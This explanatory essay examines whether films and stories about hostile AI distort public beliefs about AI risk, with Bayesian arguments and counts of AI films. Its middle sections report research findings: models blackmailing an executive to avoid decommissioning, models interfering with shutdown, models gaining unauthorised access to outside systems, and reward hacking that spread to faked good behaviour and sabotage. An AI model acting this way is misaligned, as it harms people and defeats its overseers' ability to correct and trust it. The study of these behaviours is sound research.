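If an open attack has a 5% chance and the dangers missing from films have a combined 20% chance, the total is 25%. An audience that thinks only of an attack, and doubles its chance, will put the total at 10%. It would have to overestimate the chance of an attack more than fivefold to overestimate the total. If the missing dangers came to only 2%, overestimating the chance of an attack by half would be enough. The same films could therefore make AI look too safe or too dangerous, depending on how likely the missing dangers are. A full comparison would also have to weigh each danger by the harm it would do, since an unfair refusal of benefits is far more likely than human extinction but far less harmful.

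### Adding a possibility to the list

A story can also bring a neglected danger to people's attention. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this point in reply to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010). He agreed that fiction provides little evidence but thought it could provide insight, often by suggesting a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and ought to take seriously. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis and wouldn't need this help.

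Bayes' rule shows why it matters to people. After someone observes evidence *E*, the probability of a hypothesis *H* becomes

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

If *P*(*H*), the prior probability of a hypothesis, is zero, no evidence can raise it. People don't literally give a probability of zero to things they have never thought of, but they are likely to miss evidence for them, with much the same result. A film that leads viewers to give such a possibility a 1% chance may therefore do some good, even if everything else in it is wrong.

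A commenter on Wei Dai's post said that the T-1000, the liquid-metal assassin in *Terminator 2* (1991), gave them an early idea of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently. This later helped them understand how something could do so without being like a human. But the commenter also said that a real T-1000 would have ended the film as soon as it had a clear view of its target.

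## The case that stories of hostile AI describe a real danger

Some people who worry about AI think the best-known stories about it are roughly right. In 2022 a writer who uses the name skluug published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called "AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not". It argues that a rogue AI makes a plausible villain for the same two reasons that it is a real concern:

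1. People may eventually build AI that is more powerful than they are.
2. That AI may not share their goals.

Neither premise requires robots, time travel or a war. The premises also don't yield a probability, and skluug, who admits to having no relevant expertise, doesn't offer one. Pinker and LeCun could accept both premises and still expect no conflict, because they think a machine without an urge to dominate would leave people alone. The essay is more useful on the narrower question of why the machines in these films attack.

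### Why Skynet and HAL attack

The essay responded to the journalist Kelsey Piper. On a podcast in March 2021, fellow journalist Matthew Yglesias asked her whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper takes the danger of AI seriously, but she said it didn't look much like the films, and she ridiculed the idea that robots would "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns.

In the first two *Terminator* films, Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. In *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese says that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat", including those on their own side. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed android says that Skynet learned so quickly that its operators panicked and tried to "pull the plug". Skynet had nothing against the Russians, but it launched its missiles at Russia because it knew that the counterattack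 would kill its enemies in America.

In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias points out that the two films explain Skynet's attack on humans slightly differently. He reads the first explanation as a machine applying an order to eliminate threats far too widely. In the second, the operators really are a threat, because Skynet can't achieve its goals if they turn it off. Neither film specifies those goals, so a viewer could also conclude that Skynet wants to live.

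HAL's motive in *2001* is clearer because the audience knows its orders. After it makes a mistake, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and it reads their lips. It later refuses to let one of them, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, telling him, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." In the sequel, *2010*, HAL's designer explains that officials had ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic job of reporting information accurately.

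Other fictional machines do hate people, such as AM in Harlan Ellison's story. In *The Matrix*, a program tells a prisoner that humanity is a plague, and skluug suspects that critics of *The Terminator* are sometimes thinking of that speech.

### "Worse than Terminator"

skluug concedes that the films leave out superintelligence. Skynet is supposed to be a new order of intelligence, but it never does anything especially clever, probably because there would be no film if people had no chance. As skluug sees it, anyone who makes this objection should call the real danger "worse than Terminator", which is hardly a reason to call it different.

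A harder objection is that many researchers expect a disaster unlike the ones in these stories. Dylan Matthews made this case in a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He drew on two scenarios by safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence until people depend on them, then fail and bring society down. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario really was more like *The Terminator*. His other scenario was less like the film.

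Yglesias thinks the films also get the politics right. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor destroys the research behind Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed Skynet's creation. Armies that fear falling behind their rivals will keep building such systems, so blowing up one laboratory can't solve the problem.

Piper and others who dislike the comparison mostly worry about its effect on listeners. Piper thinks lurid science fiction has damaged work on AI risk, because people who hear about it picture the films and decide it is ridiculous. In 2018 Yudkowsky complained to the podcaster Sam Harris about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. skluug replies that a comparison's accuracy doesn't depend on how it sounds, and that people find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, which is what AI risk researchers fear. Denying the resemblance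 and then describing a machine that kills everyone may confuse people more than admitting the similarity would.

The two sides disagree more about what a listener means by "like *The Terminator*" than about AI. The comparison is accurate if the listener means a machine that turns on its makers, but not if they mean armed androids. It would interest a film fan but may well put off an engineer or a government official.

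### What agreement among writers is worth

skluug ends by suggesting that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might actually happen. If so, the sheer number of such stories could count as evidence. How much it counts depends on whether the writers reached the idea separately.

Suppose a writer is 10% more likely to imagine hostile AI in a world where AI will turn out hostile than in one where it won't. By Bayes' rule, one such story multiplies the odds of hostile AI by 1.1. A hundred writers who had the idea independently would multiply the odds by

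1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800,

enough to turn odds of a thousand to one against into almost fourteen to one in favour. But if ninety-nine of them got the idea from the first, all hundred stories together still multiply the odds by only 1.1.

Writers' stories about hostile AI are far from independent of one another. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) describes thousands of novels, scripts and other works that repeat the same myths about AI. Scientists don't provide an independent check either. When Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines would probably take control at some stage, he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). I. J. Good, the mathematician who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*.

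Even the 10% figure is on the high side, because Čapek and Kubrick had no advanced AI to observe, and a rebellion makes a good plot whether or not it will ever happen. A writer might still have reasoned well about what a powerful machine would do, but readers can check that reasoning themselves, and the number of people who repeated it adds very little evidence.

### How real systems behave in tests

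Researchers can now compare the films with real systems. In Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, a language model handled email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to decommission the model and was having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), whose title borrows the diagnosis of HAL, reports that researchers then ran similar scenarios on 16 leading models, with the highest blackmail rates between 79% and 96%.

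The models' written reasoning resembles HAL's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical example from a model instructed to serve American interests. The model wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, and chose to use it anyway. Its motive was instrumental, with no sign of hatred for Kyle.

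*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, a safety organisation, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to test whether they would let someone switch them off in the middle of a task. Several interfered with the shutdown to finish the task, in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

These rates come from situations that researchers built to provoke the behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the researchers deliberately removed the acceptable ways out or pushed the model towards a particular choice, and that Anthropic hasn't seen such blackmail in practice. The paper also offers a more mundane explanation for the shutdown results. Training rewards models mainly for correct final answers, so they may learn to get around anything that stops them from reaching one, including an off switch.

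The storytelling filter applies to the blackmail test too. This test is more famous than thousands of others partly because a cornered machine, a guilty secret and a deadline make a good scene. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral".

Newer models do much better on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of Kutasov and colleagues' work, states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But a perfect score on a famous test doesn't prove good character. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks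 can't rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

Some evidence also involves real organisations rather than invented companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. None of this resembles a rebellion, but an AI still broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

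Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. That rate is misleadingly low because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed those. Anthropic had found the first three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have been online, a rate of one in 47,000. Neither rate includes an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.

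Less serious lapses are more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, for example, a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal effects.

### Models that have read the stories

*The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, September 2026), a piece for the American broadcaster NPR, discussed the long history of killer AI in cinema. Hollywood may have foreseen hostile AI, or fiction may have helped cause it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, including novels, scripts and plot summaries about hostile AI, so they may behave like HAL partly because they were trained on stories about HAL.

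Anthropic researchers found an early sign of this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They examined an early assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down, using influence functions to estimate how much passages in the training data raised or lowered the probability of that answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the most influential passages were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often one that wants to survive. In similar examples with a much smaller model, the most influential passages mostly just shared words with the answer.

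Some of the influence came from nonfiction. When the assistant said that its goal was to become superintelligent and gather resources, the most influential passages were almost entirely articles about the risks of AI. One argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch. Another passage that encouraged the answer about shutdown was about a human being's will to survive. A model could therefore pick up self-preservation from warnings about AI or from writing about people, even if it had never read a story about hostile AI.

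Developers have for some time taken seriously the possibility that stories of hostile AI could lead AI to misbehave. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that text predicting misbehaviour by AI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and suggests filtering it out of training data. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writes that training models on stories of AI rebellion "could inadvertently shape their priors or expectations about their own behavior".

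*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment on how text about AI affects the language models trained on it. The researchers trained four versions of a small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only what the training text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and passages about menacing non-human minds such as HAL, together about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems misbehaved in one set of documents and behaved well in the other.

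The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
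|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about AI clearly made a difference, but the table doesn't show that hostile stories made a model strongly inclined to misbehave. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, and the model trained on ordinary text did so only slightly less often. Adding documents about misbehaving AI removed that slight inclination towards good behaviour in familiar situations and changed nothing in others. Documents about good behaviour had a far larger effect.

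These models hadn't yet had post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, and with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the version trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI ended up better than the ordinary one. The bad examples may have made bad behaviour easier to recognise and remove in later training. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

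The experiment also can't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing. The filter removed news and research as well as stories like HAL's, and the invented documents ranged from film plots to textbook chapters.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the results were in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The damage from the documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In more realistic conversations, the models that had read about well-behaved or misbehaving AI usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set of documents. There was no significant difference when the models worked as agents. The model that had read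 about well-behaved AI did better on the blackmail test, which was one of the few exceptions.

Kutasov and colleagues think stories matter more. In their view, Claude treated the blackmail scenario as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on expectations about how an AI would behave in one, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. In a related test involving sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character.

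Researchers had a model write stories about admirable AI, then trained models on those stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly.

This shows that good stories can help, but it is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem. A remedy can work without removing the cause, as aspirin does with headaches. Kutasov and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the hostile stories. They also reduced misbehaviour from 22% to almost nothing without using any fiction about AI, by training on conversations in which the assistant advised a person about an ethical dilemma. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

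Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrowed this to fiction, although the phrase could equally cover news stories and safety research. Futurism accused the company of blaming humanity at large for its product's behaviour. The complaint is fair about responsibility, since Anthropic chose the training data and admitted that its post-training at the time hadn't improved the behaviour. But Anthropic could still be right about the cause.

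### Foresight or imitation?

A model that has read about HAL may act like HAL because it is copying the story, or because writers correctly worked out what a machine with a goal would do. The behaviour is likely in either case, so observing it does little to show which explanation is true. Similarly, if readers of a novel about a bank run rushed to withdraw their savings, the bank might well fail, but the novelist would deserve little credit for predicting a failure the novel helped to cause.

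Claude's threatening email to Kyle shows that the danger isn't confined to fiction. The Next Web (2026) suggests that Claude was completing a familiar pattern, a much less mysterious explanation than a machine having goals of its own, but Kyle would have received the email either way. An AI that imitated Skynet while controlling real weapons could kill as many people as one that had thought of the plan itself.

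The difference matters more for what developers should do. If imitation is the main cause, training on better text might largely fix the behaviour. Imitation might even make human defeat less likely, since an AI that learned villainy from films could also copy the villains' mistakes, such as announcing a plan too early, though this is speculation. If the behaviour comes from pursuing goals, it could persist however the stories change and grow worse as systems become more capable.

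AI systems can clearly misbehave without having learned from stories. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program was not trained on any text, but instead of finishing the race it drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire. It pursued a goal its makers didn't intend, which is skluug's second premise on a very small scale, although it had no concept of protecting itself.

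Language models can learn worse habits from similar rewards. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models practised on programming tasks that contained loopholes. The models learned to cheat, then began to feign good behaviour and sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained them to do. Changing one line in how the instructions described the cheating reduced this spread from cheating to other bad behaviour by 75% to 90%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that the spread disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the link between cheating and being bad. The models learned to cheat from rewards, but they probably learned to associate cheating with lying and sabotage from human writing.

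*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks the problem could become much worse once models start to see themselves as superhuman AI, because human writing about superhuman AI is much darker than human writing about helpful assistants.

A cleaner test would use a capable model trained on no text about hostile AI. The closest so far is Talkie, a language model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. According to The Decoder, such models could help show which traits all language models share and which come from a particular body of text. But Talkie is too weak to run a company's email, and its cutoff is not quite early enough to exclude text about hostile AI, since *R.U.R.* had been in print for a decade by then and *Frankenstein* for more than a century.

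## What counts of AI films and stories show

A content analysis of films can test the claims that too many fictional machines turn on their makers and that people almost always beat them. It must record whether each film's AI is hostile to test the first claim, and also who wins to test the second. Most counts so far don't record who wins.

### How often people lose

One amateur count does record who wins. In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, published on the website Fictionphile, the science fiction writer Boyd sorted 157 films, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Mercy* (2026), by what their AIs do to humanity.

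| Outcome | What it means | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doom | The film has an AI, but it doesn't cause a catastrophe that could end humanity | 56 | 36% |
| Threat averted | The AI becomes dangerous, and someone stops it | 81 | 52% |
| Full doom | The machines win for good, for example by killing, enslaving or permanently ruling people | 20 | 13% |

An AI threatens people in 81 + 20 = 101 of the 157 films, or 64%. People lose in 20 of those 101 films, or 20%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all the films in which people lose:

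101/157 × 20/101 = 20/157 ≈ 13%.

Both claims therefore look right about what happens on screen. Nearly two-thirds of the films contain a dangerous AI, and people defeat it about four times out of five.

The article has some inconsistencies. It mentions a dataset of 61 films in one place, probably a leftover from an earlier version, and it says roughly one film in nine ends in full doom, while the table gives about one in eight. Boyd also defines a fourth outcome, for films that end with the threat unresolved, but the table has no row for it. Such films may be counted among the 81 averted threats. If ten of the 81 were unresolved, and people went on to lose half of those conflicts, the share of films that end in defeat would rise from 13% to 16%.

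A bigger problem is that the threats vary in size. Boyd's averted threats range from a military network that nearly launches its missiles to a killer doll, which couldn't conquer humanity even if nobody stopped it. If 40 of the 81 averted threats are that small, an AI threatens humanity in only 61 of the 157 films (39%), and people lose in 20 of those 61 (33%). People still lose in 13% of all the films, because leaving out the small threats changes neither the 20 losses nor the 157 films. The 13% is therefore more reliable than the figures for how often AI threatens humanity and how often people then lose, but the argument about fiction is mostly about those two figures.

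The 20 defeats are open to dispute as well. Boyd counts *Oblivion* (2013) as full doom because machines have already devastated the Earth when the film begins, although it ends with the hero carrying a bomb into the machine and destroying it. *The Terminator* has a similar history of nuclear war and long machine occupation, yet Boyd counts its threat as averted, "sort of". Classifying films strictly by their last scene would take *Oblivion* out of the full-doom class, while classifying them by their worst event might put *The Terminator* in. The class is so small that moving five films out of it would reduce the chance of defeat from 20% to 15%.

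None of the full-doom films that Boyd names shows people dying out without a fight. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* the scientists resist, in *Terminator 3* (2003) the heroes try to prevent the war, and in *The Matrix* a rebellion is under way. This fits the selection formula's prediction that sudden defeat should almost never appear in fiction.

Boyd also noticed, without counting, that people usually beat a machine that has a single body, because they can shoot or crush it. The machines that win tend to be part of something people depend on, such as a nuclear arsenal or the simulated world of *The Matrix*. A real AI that could copy itself between data centres would have more in common with the machines that win.

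### Comparing the films with beliefs about real AI

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is unclear whether 64% is too much conflict and 20% too little defeat. The table compares Boyd's films with three invented sets of beliefs.

| | Chance of conflict | Chance of human defeat, given a conflict | Chance of losing to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's films | 64% | 20% | 13% |
| Conflict is unlikely but deadly | 10% | 90% | 9% |
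| Sceptic | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The second row describes someone who thinks AI will probably never turn on people, but would almost certainly win if it did. If that person is right, films overstate the chance of conflict more than sixfold and understate the chance that people would lose one by a factor of four and a half. The two errors nearly cancel, so a viewer who took the films at face value would end up with about the right amount of worry. But they would also expect people to survive four conflicts out of five, and might think it safe to wait for the first one before doing anything about AI.

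The sceptic thinks that machines have no reason to attack and that people could easily switch them off if they did. If that is right, films overstate the chance of conflict by a factor of about 32 and the chance that people would lose it by a factor of four. Together, these make losing to AI look more than a hundred times too likely.

By the pessimist's estimates, films understate every danger, but they understate human defeat much more than conflict. The films' figure for conflict, 64%, isn't far below the pessimist's 90%, but the pessimist's figure for defeat is almost five times theirs.

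Films overstate the risk of conflict with AI for anyone who puts it below 64%, and understate the risk of defeat for anyone who puts the chance of humans losing such a conflict above 20%. Many people who worry about AI probably hold both views, so they can consistently make both complaints. The combined chance that a conflict happens and humans lose it is 13% in films. The 1,321 researchers who estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment gave answers on both sides of that figure, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

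### How often the machine is the villain

The largest count is *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, a newsletter about statistics and popular culture. It used a model trained to pick out films with an AI character from more than 24,000 Wikipedia summaries and classify the character as a friend or a foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade. It is a villain about half the time, and that share has stayed about the same for seventy years.

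The newsletter concludes that, according to mainstream entertainment, there is "roughly a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation". That doesn't follow, because a villain can have much smaller ambitions. HAL, for example, kills most of the people on one spacecraft and never threatens anyone else. Choosing between friend and foe also doesn't work for a film like *Terminator 2*, which has one of each.

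The steady share of villains, if it is real, suggests that the share depends more on what makes a plot work than on evidence about real machines. Over those seventy years computers went from room-sized calculators to agents that write software. If writers had been responding to that change, the share would probably have risen or fallen at some point.

But mistakes by the model could produce the same pattern, and the newsletter doesn't report how often the model was right. Random mistakes pull any share towards one half. If AI were really the villain in 30% of films, and the model classified 80% of those films and 80% of the rest correctly, it would report 38%. A model that guessed at random would report about half in every decade. Checking a few hundred of the summaries by hand would show how serious this problem is.

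In the peer-reviewed study *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), management researchers Peiro, Loup and Aroles also used software to sort films. They searched the film database IMDb for keywords about robots and AI, found 113 films, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. Their program divided the text into short passages and grouped those that used similar words. The researchers then read and named the groups.

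| Name of group | Typical words | Share of sorted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | grab, door, shoot, gun, truck | 27% |
| Support | ship, rebel, battle, imperial, falcon | 22% |
| Relationship | human, replica, created, future | 17% |
| Production | tell, know, must, need, suggest | 14% |
| Rule | says, ask, answer, phone, matrix | 12% |
| Institution | computer, president, soviet, military | 8% |

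The percentages are shares of passages, not films, so the first row doesn't mean that AI is hostile in 27% of films. A film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis, and another 27% of the text didn't fit any group. The typical words also have little to do with whose side the AI is on. Those for "antagonist" describe gunfights, and those for "support" describe space battles. Colossus, which takes over the world, comes under "institution" because its story involves a president and the Soviet Union. HAL is also under "institution", and the machines of *The Matrix* are under "rule".

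Two film series also strongly influence the result. The ten *Star Wars* films and six *Terminator* films make up about a seventh of the list, yet they dominate the two largest groups, which together hold almost half of the sorted passages.

The study by Peiro and colleagues is more useful for its distinction between AI as an individual and AI as a system. The Terminator is an individual that people can run from, while the Matrix is a system they live inside. Researchers who count villains easily record individuals but can miss systems, especially those with no face or voice.

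### Why the counts disagree

Boyd finds a dangerous AI in 64% of films, and the newsletter Stat Significant finds a villainous one in about half. The gap may come from the choice of films. Boyd looked for films about AI, and an AI at the centre of a plot has to cause some trouble. Stat Significant used a model to find any film with an AI character, which brought in many harmless robots in minor roles.

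Nobody has a complete list of AI films to sample from. Peiro and colleagues tried to find them all and found 113. If one in fifty of the newsletter's 24,000 films had an AI character, there would be 480. The shorter lists also contain some odd choices. Peiro and colleagues include the codebreaking drama *The Imitation Game*. Boyd discusses the recent *Dune* films, which are set long after a revolt against thinking machines and show hardly any such machines.

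Keyword searches can also miss older stories. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that many early stories about AI never use the term. Instead, they chose 115 fictional AI systems with the help of seven experts (six critics and one writer) from Japan's association of science-fiction writers. The experts knew the older stories, but the team deliberately looked for variety, so rare kinds of AI probably make up a larger share of the list than of fiction. The systems fell into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The team arranged these by intelligence and resemblance to humans, not by danger, so their results can't show how often AI is hostile.

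Results also depend on whether researchers count films or characters. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) examined 134 films but counted only 108 robots, because it counted each robot once, even if the robot appeared in several sequels. Suppose a sample contains ten films from one series, all with the same friendly robot, and ten unrelated films, each with a different hostile robot. Half of the films have a hostile robot, but 91% of the robots (ten of eleven) are hostile. Counting robots is better for studying what writers invent, while counting films comes closer to measuring what audiences see.

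Some categories don't measure danger, even though they sound as if they do. Saffari and colleagues sorted robots by occupation and found that 47% were soldiers or service assistants. In a further 15% of films, a robot began as a servant and then left its job, which is not necessarily a rebellion. One of their examples is Andrew in *Bicentennial Man* (1999), who wants to become human and harms nobody. The soldier category includes both the murderous T-1000 and Chappie, a childlike police robot. They also list the AI in *Her* as a servant who keeps her job, although she leaves at the end of the film.

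A bleak future is also different from a hostile machine. *Blade Runner* (1982) is set in a dark, polluted city where a corporation makes artificial people for dangerous work. Boyd classes it as "no doom" because the artificial people don't threaten civilisation, but a researcher counting dystopias would group it with *The Terminator*. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) records the kind of future and the AI's role separately. Rebellious AIs tended to be independent, to have general intelligence and to appear in very violent films. In other films, people and AI lived together, especially when the AI looked after people or managed things for them. The sample was only nine films, too few for meaningful percentages.

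Counts of rebellions also leave out most of what people fear about AI. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and groups the hopes and fears in them into four pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
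| Power over others | AI turning against people |

Only the last fear involves a machine that attacks. The table pairs every hope with a fear by design, so it can't show whether writers are more hopeful or more fearful. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* categorizes hopes and fears but doesn't count how often they appear, so it isn't evidence that stories about AI are evenly balanced.

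The counts also depend on how they treat popularity. Saffari and colleagues used films with an IMDb score above 5 and mostly chose ones that were popular at the time, so a third of their films came from the previous five years and fewer than 6% from before 1980. Valdivia Alonso required at least 200,000 IMDb votes. Boyd gives a famous film the same weight as an obscure one, but notes that some of the best-known AI films end in full doom. If the 20 films that end in defeat had on average twice the audience of the others, defeat would make up 23% of what people watched rather than 13%. That would be above the researchers' mean estimate of 16% instead of below it.

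Films are hard to sort by country. *Untold AI* gives Hungary the best-reviewed AI films in the world entirely because of *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), a Hollywood film shot largely in Budapest. Peiro and colleagues go by the director's nationality, which would make the same film Canadian. They also note that China and India sold the most cinema tickets in 2019, but that Chinese and Indian films mostly stay in their home markets. Lists that rely on films famous in the West may therefore miss much of what the two largest audiences watch.

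### Comparing fictional decisions with a language model's

Instead of counting plots, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, looked at individual decisions by fictional machines and asked whether people would approve of them. They then tested whether a real language model agreed with those people. They built the test in four steps:

1. They asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision. It named 824, including 95 scientific books.
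2. The model recalled the important decisions in each work, described each situation in general terms, and added other things the machine could have done, both good and bad. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.
3. Three people labelled the answers to 51 of the questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral.
4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, judged the same answers.

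One question puts the reader in Skynet's position just before it attacks. The answers are to launch the missiles or take one of six other actions, such as asking human experts to check its reasoning. The three people rejected the launch and approved all six alternatives, and so did Gemini when it had written rules to follow.

| | Agreement with the three people |
|---|---|
| What the fictional machines did | 21.2% |
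| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the best written rules | 95.8% |

This evidence that fiction exaggerates how badly machines behave is weaker than it looks, because the 51 questions came from only six works. In three of them, *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*, machines kill people. A fourth, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is nonfiction, and one of its questions is about the paperclip maximiser. Sermanet and colleagues also asked for works with ethical decisions in them, which excludes robots that just do their jobs.

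The 21.2% comes from an even smaller sample. Each question has one original decision, so the figure covers at most 51 decisions, and the only fraction of 51 or fewer decisions that rounds to 21.2% is 7 out of 33. The three people therefore probably approved of seven decisions and disapproved of 26. The main results also leave out every answer on which they were divided. Those answers are likely to be the hard ones, so leaving them out makes the test easier for Gemini.

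The plots came from a model's memory, which wasn't always accurate. In the model's version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks to save the planet, whereas in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors don't matter much for a test of ethics, because an invented dilemma can be just as hard as a real plot. The errors matter more if the 21.2% is supposed to describe fiction.

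The percentages in the table also measure different things. The fictional machines' figure is the share of their actions that people approved of, while Gemini's is the share of answers it labelled the same way people did. Gemini never had to run a spaceship or control missiles, and labelling murder as undesirable is much easier than doing the right thing over a long task with something at stake. The jump from 79.4% to 95.8% is hard to interpret too, because the question changed. Without rules, Gemini had to say whether an answer was desirable, while with rules it had to say whether the answer broke them, which is usually easier. With only the rule "Do what is best for humanity", it reached 91%. One of the sets of rules that scored 95.8% was a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws.

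But when Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad, its agreement with people fell to 23.3%, about the same as the fictional machines'. The best set of rules brought agreement back to 92.3%, but it was over 300,000 characters long. A model's good judgement may therefore be little protection against someone who instructs it to do harm.

The project also included a much larger analysis, in which a model tagged the causes of fictional machines' bad decisions across 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common were misinterpreting instructions (14.8%) and a utilitarian calculation (14.6%), such as sacrificing some people to save more. Conflicting goals accounted for 11.9%, self-preservation for 5.1% and a lack of empathy for only 0.5%. Hatred and pride aren't among the ten most common causes. If the tags are roughly right, Pinker's complaint that fiction gives machines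 a human lust for power applies to fewer stories than the famous examples suggest. But the model failed to recall that Skynet acted out of self-preservation, so it may have got many other motives wrong too, and self-preservation could account for more than 5.1%.

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that misread instructions, the most common cause of AI going wrong in fiction, don't match the reality of modern AI, because Gemini understood what people wanted. They add that an AI powerful enough to turn the world into paperclips would probably have the common sense to see that nobody had asked for this. This is a fair criticism of stories where a brilliant machine takes an order too literally, but it doesn't show that a machine with common sense would act on it. In Anthropic's test, a model used the executive's affair after acknowledging that doing so could count as blackmail.

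## Whether fiction changes what people believe about AI

A skew in fiction matters only if audiences absorb it, and experts tend to assume they do. The researchers whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought science fiction influenced the public's view of AI more than anything else, and they mentioned *The Terminator* most often.

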